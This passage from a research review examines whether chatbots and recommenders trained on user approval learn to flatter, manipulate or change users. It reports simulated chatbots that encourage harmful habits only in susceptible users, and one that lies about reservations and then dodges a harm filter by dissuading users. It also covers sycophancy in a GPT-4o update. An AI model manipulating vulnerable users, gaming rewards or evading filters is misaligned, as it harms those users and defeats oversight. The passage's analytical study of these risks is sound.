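Many people who bring a problem to a human or AI therapist would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement to keep drinking. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of these susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to give everyone else suitable advice.

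Some invented scores show how targeting susceptible users can raise the average. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while everyone else gives encouragement 2 and good advice 8. Giving everyone good advice averages 7.92, and giving everyone encouragement averages 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else good advice averages 8.02. The improvement is tiny, but no policy that treats everyone alike can match it. A developer might miss the problem because 98% of conversations look fine.

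The chatbot can also learn to target susceptible users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use colour even faster than it had learned to use character. In another, the opening messages were the same for both groups, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type as they talked. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. With this kind of personalisation, the chatbot identifies people whose judgement is already easy to exploit rather than making anyone more gullible.

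The remedies had mixed results. Adding examples from public safety datasets did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbots' scores on standard tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree), but those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original.

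The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot still had an incentive to change what users wanted. It stopped lying about reservations and instead talked users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

The simulated users were language models instructed what to like, so the main rival explanation for these results is that the chatbots may have learned to satisfy those instructions. Real people might be less consistent or less forgiving. The paper argues that only a small minority of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones, which seems plausible. It also cites a user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on the judgements of real annotators led models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. That study is evidence of deception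 by a trained model, but again not of a change in what anybody wanted.

### An update that users liked

Companies have since trained models on feedback from real users, as with Meta's use of heart emojis and Cursor's rapid retraining, both described earlier. The best-documented failure is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI reported that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

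Users' approval served as a reward signal in training and also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. These results were good, and so were most of the automated test results. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it launched the model because users seemed to like it.

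The second use of approval matters because it was not independent of the first. If users tend to approve of flattery, a comparison based on their approval will favour the same flattery that training on their approval produced. Such a comparison also selects between models, which carries the risks discussed earlier.

How much the ratings contributed is less certain. OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift towards flattery, but it called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The company published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear whether the other changes alone would have caused the shift.

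Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model earned better ratings by changing what people wanted. The simplest reading is that many users already liked agreement, at least in the moment, and that training rewarded the model for it. The users whom the model urged to act impulsively may have changed as a result, but OpenAI reported no measurements of that. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that it would block a launch over such problems even if users' ratings were good.

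### What flattery does to people

Experiments can measure both how people rate flattery and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 language models requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, about 49% more often than human advisers did. When a Reddit forum's community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

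They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read advice that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of supportive advice compared with critical advice, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

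| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the advice. They trusted it more than the other half did, but it changed both groups' judgement by about the same amount.

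A developer who trained on these ratings would reward advice that made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. Whether this creates a direct influence incentive depends on why people rated the advice highly. They may have done so because it convinced them that they were right, or they may have thought so from the start and enjoyed the agreement. In the second case, their greater certainty is a side effect that adds nothing to the chatbot's reward. Cheng and colleagues measured certainty and ratings after the same conversation, so their results fit either explanation.

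To choose between the two accounts, a researcher would need to know how someone would rate supportive advice if their certainty had stayed where critical advice would have left it. This is the comparison used to define an instrumental control incentive (ICI). An experiment can't arrange it directly, but giving supportive advice to people who are already as certain as they can be might come close. The distinction may matter little to the person receiving the advice, since training on ratings would encourage such advice under both accounts.

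Comparing flattery with critical advice is a weakness of the design. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, reports that one version of GPT-4o in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The gap of 1.03 points could therefore come from flattery, condemnation, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as support. The flattering chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

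The experiments also measured people only once, straight after a short exchange. A person who feels more in the right about a quarrel has changed their judgement of one event, and perhaps what they intend to do. Longer studies would be needed to find out whether people come to want different things from their friends or their chatbot. The month-long trials described earlier come closer to measuring this, because they recorded whom people would choose to confide in and whether they planned to seek AI companionship. However, they did not test whether changes in these would raise a chatbot's reward.

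### Ratings of disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. They had AI classifiers examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without anyone reading the raw text. The classifiers checked for three risks: that a user would come to hold false beliefs about reality, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over an important personal decision or action. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

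These categories fit the distinctions needed here fairly well. When users risked forming false beliefs, the chatbot had usually agreed enthusiastically with something they had already said, and it rarely made things up outright. Users who left a moral judgement to the chatbot had nearly always asked it for one, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong. In most of these cases, the chatbot seems to have given users what they were looking for.

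Besides measuring the risk of harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that it had happened. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed, and had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result. Most still believed the theories. Others regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted, saying that the words were not really theirs. The researchers found no evidence in this sample that anyone had taken on value judgements that were not their own, which is the category nearest to a change in preferences. But the method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, which a successfully influenced user like Bob would never do.

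Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of actual harm to the user's value judgements or actions received a much smaller share than average. This is partly a result of how harm was detected, because the classifiers often identified it by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly.

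The ratings can't show that users prefer disempowering answers to better ones, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. Someone in distress might approve of a long, sympathetic reply whether or not it made a decision for them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so topic is less likely to explain it.

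Their last experiment comes closer to measuring an incentive, because it tests the kind of model that supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of N answers. A larger N makes the selection stricter, so a preference model that favoured disempowerment would pick disempowering answers more often as N grew. The share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly changed.

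This preference model thus neither strongly rewarded nor strongly penalized disempowerment on these prompts, although raw user ratings appear to reward it. The effect of users' approval on a chatbot seems to depend on what else the developer rewards, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of its weakened main reward signal. The test scored single answers, so it couldn't detect any reward that a chatbot might earn later from a user it had changed.

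### Feeds and attitudes

For social media, the best evidence of an effect on people comes from experiments that assign feeds at random. The study of X described earlier switched people between the platform's algorithm and a chronological feed, which differ in many ways at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested the effect of one kind of content. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded, for a week. The extension raised posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents for some participants and lowered them for others. This altered affective polarization, meaning people's hostility towards the opposing party.

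The researchers randomly assigned the order of the posts, so differences in who chose to read hostile posts can't explain the result. The result supports the first causal link, from a ranking system's actions to the user's state of mind. But people willing to install such an extension may differ from other users, and a change measured over a week may fade.

The researchers chose the ranking, so their experiment did not test whether X's own algorithm would gain from making people hostile. It could gain in two ways. Hostile posts may attract more clicks from everyone, in which case the change in attitudes is a side effect. Or hostile users may click more later on, in which case the algorithm has a direct incentive to make them hostile. To separate these possibilities, the researchers could give all participants the same feed after the week of reordered feeds and compare how much they used it.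 If the group that had seen more hostility used it more, that would be evidence that the algorithm gains from changing people.

The experiment also offers only loose support for the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. Their simulated users became more partisan after seeing posts from the other side, whatever the tone. The X experiment varied the hostility of posts but not their political direction. If polarised users were profitable, a real recommender might therefore polarise them by a quite different method from the simulated one.

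### Changing the answer but not the person

All this evidence relies at some point on what people report through ratings, clicks or survey answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments in which researchers deliberately changed such reports while trying not to change people's underlying preferences.

A system that learns from people's comparisons has to assume how they make them. Suppose someone watches two short clips of a car that loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal six moves away. In the first clip, the car makes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −1. In the second, it makes two moves towards the goal, for a total of −2. A viewer who compares points scored prefers the first clip, while one who compares the quality of the decisions prefers the second, because going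 for the coin leaves the car four moves further from the goal than it could have been. Both viewers want the same thing from the car, but if the system assumes the wrong kind of comparison, it will infer the wrong reward function from their answers.

The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's answers into line with the system's assumption:

- They displayed the relevant totals next to each clip. People then followed the intended rule closely, but this requires knowing the reward function that the system is supposed to learn.
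- They trained people to apply a particular rule. This also worked well, but when people had to use what they had learned in a new task, they stopped conforming to one of the rules, possibly from fatigue.
- They changed only the wording of the question. This had significant effects for some rules and in some settings, but not for all of them.

No agent in these experiments was trying to earn reward, so they are not evidence of an incentive. They do offer another explanation for changes in feedback. If users' ratings rise over several months, the users may now want something different, or they may be answering in a different way. A chatbot could in principle cause the second change too, for example by suggesting what a good answer looks like before asking for a rating.

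The DR-MDP does not distinguish a change in what a person wants from a change in how it is measured, because its reward functions are the learned ones. If rewording a question changes the result, R_θ has changed, even if the person's wishes have not. To find out which has happened, a developer needs a measure of what people want that is separate from the training feedback and is taken either before the system could affect them or from a comparable group that never used it.
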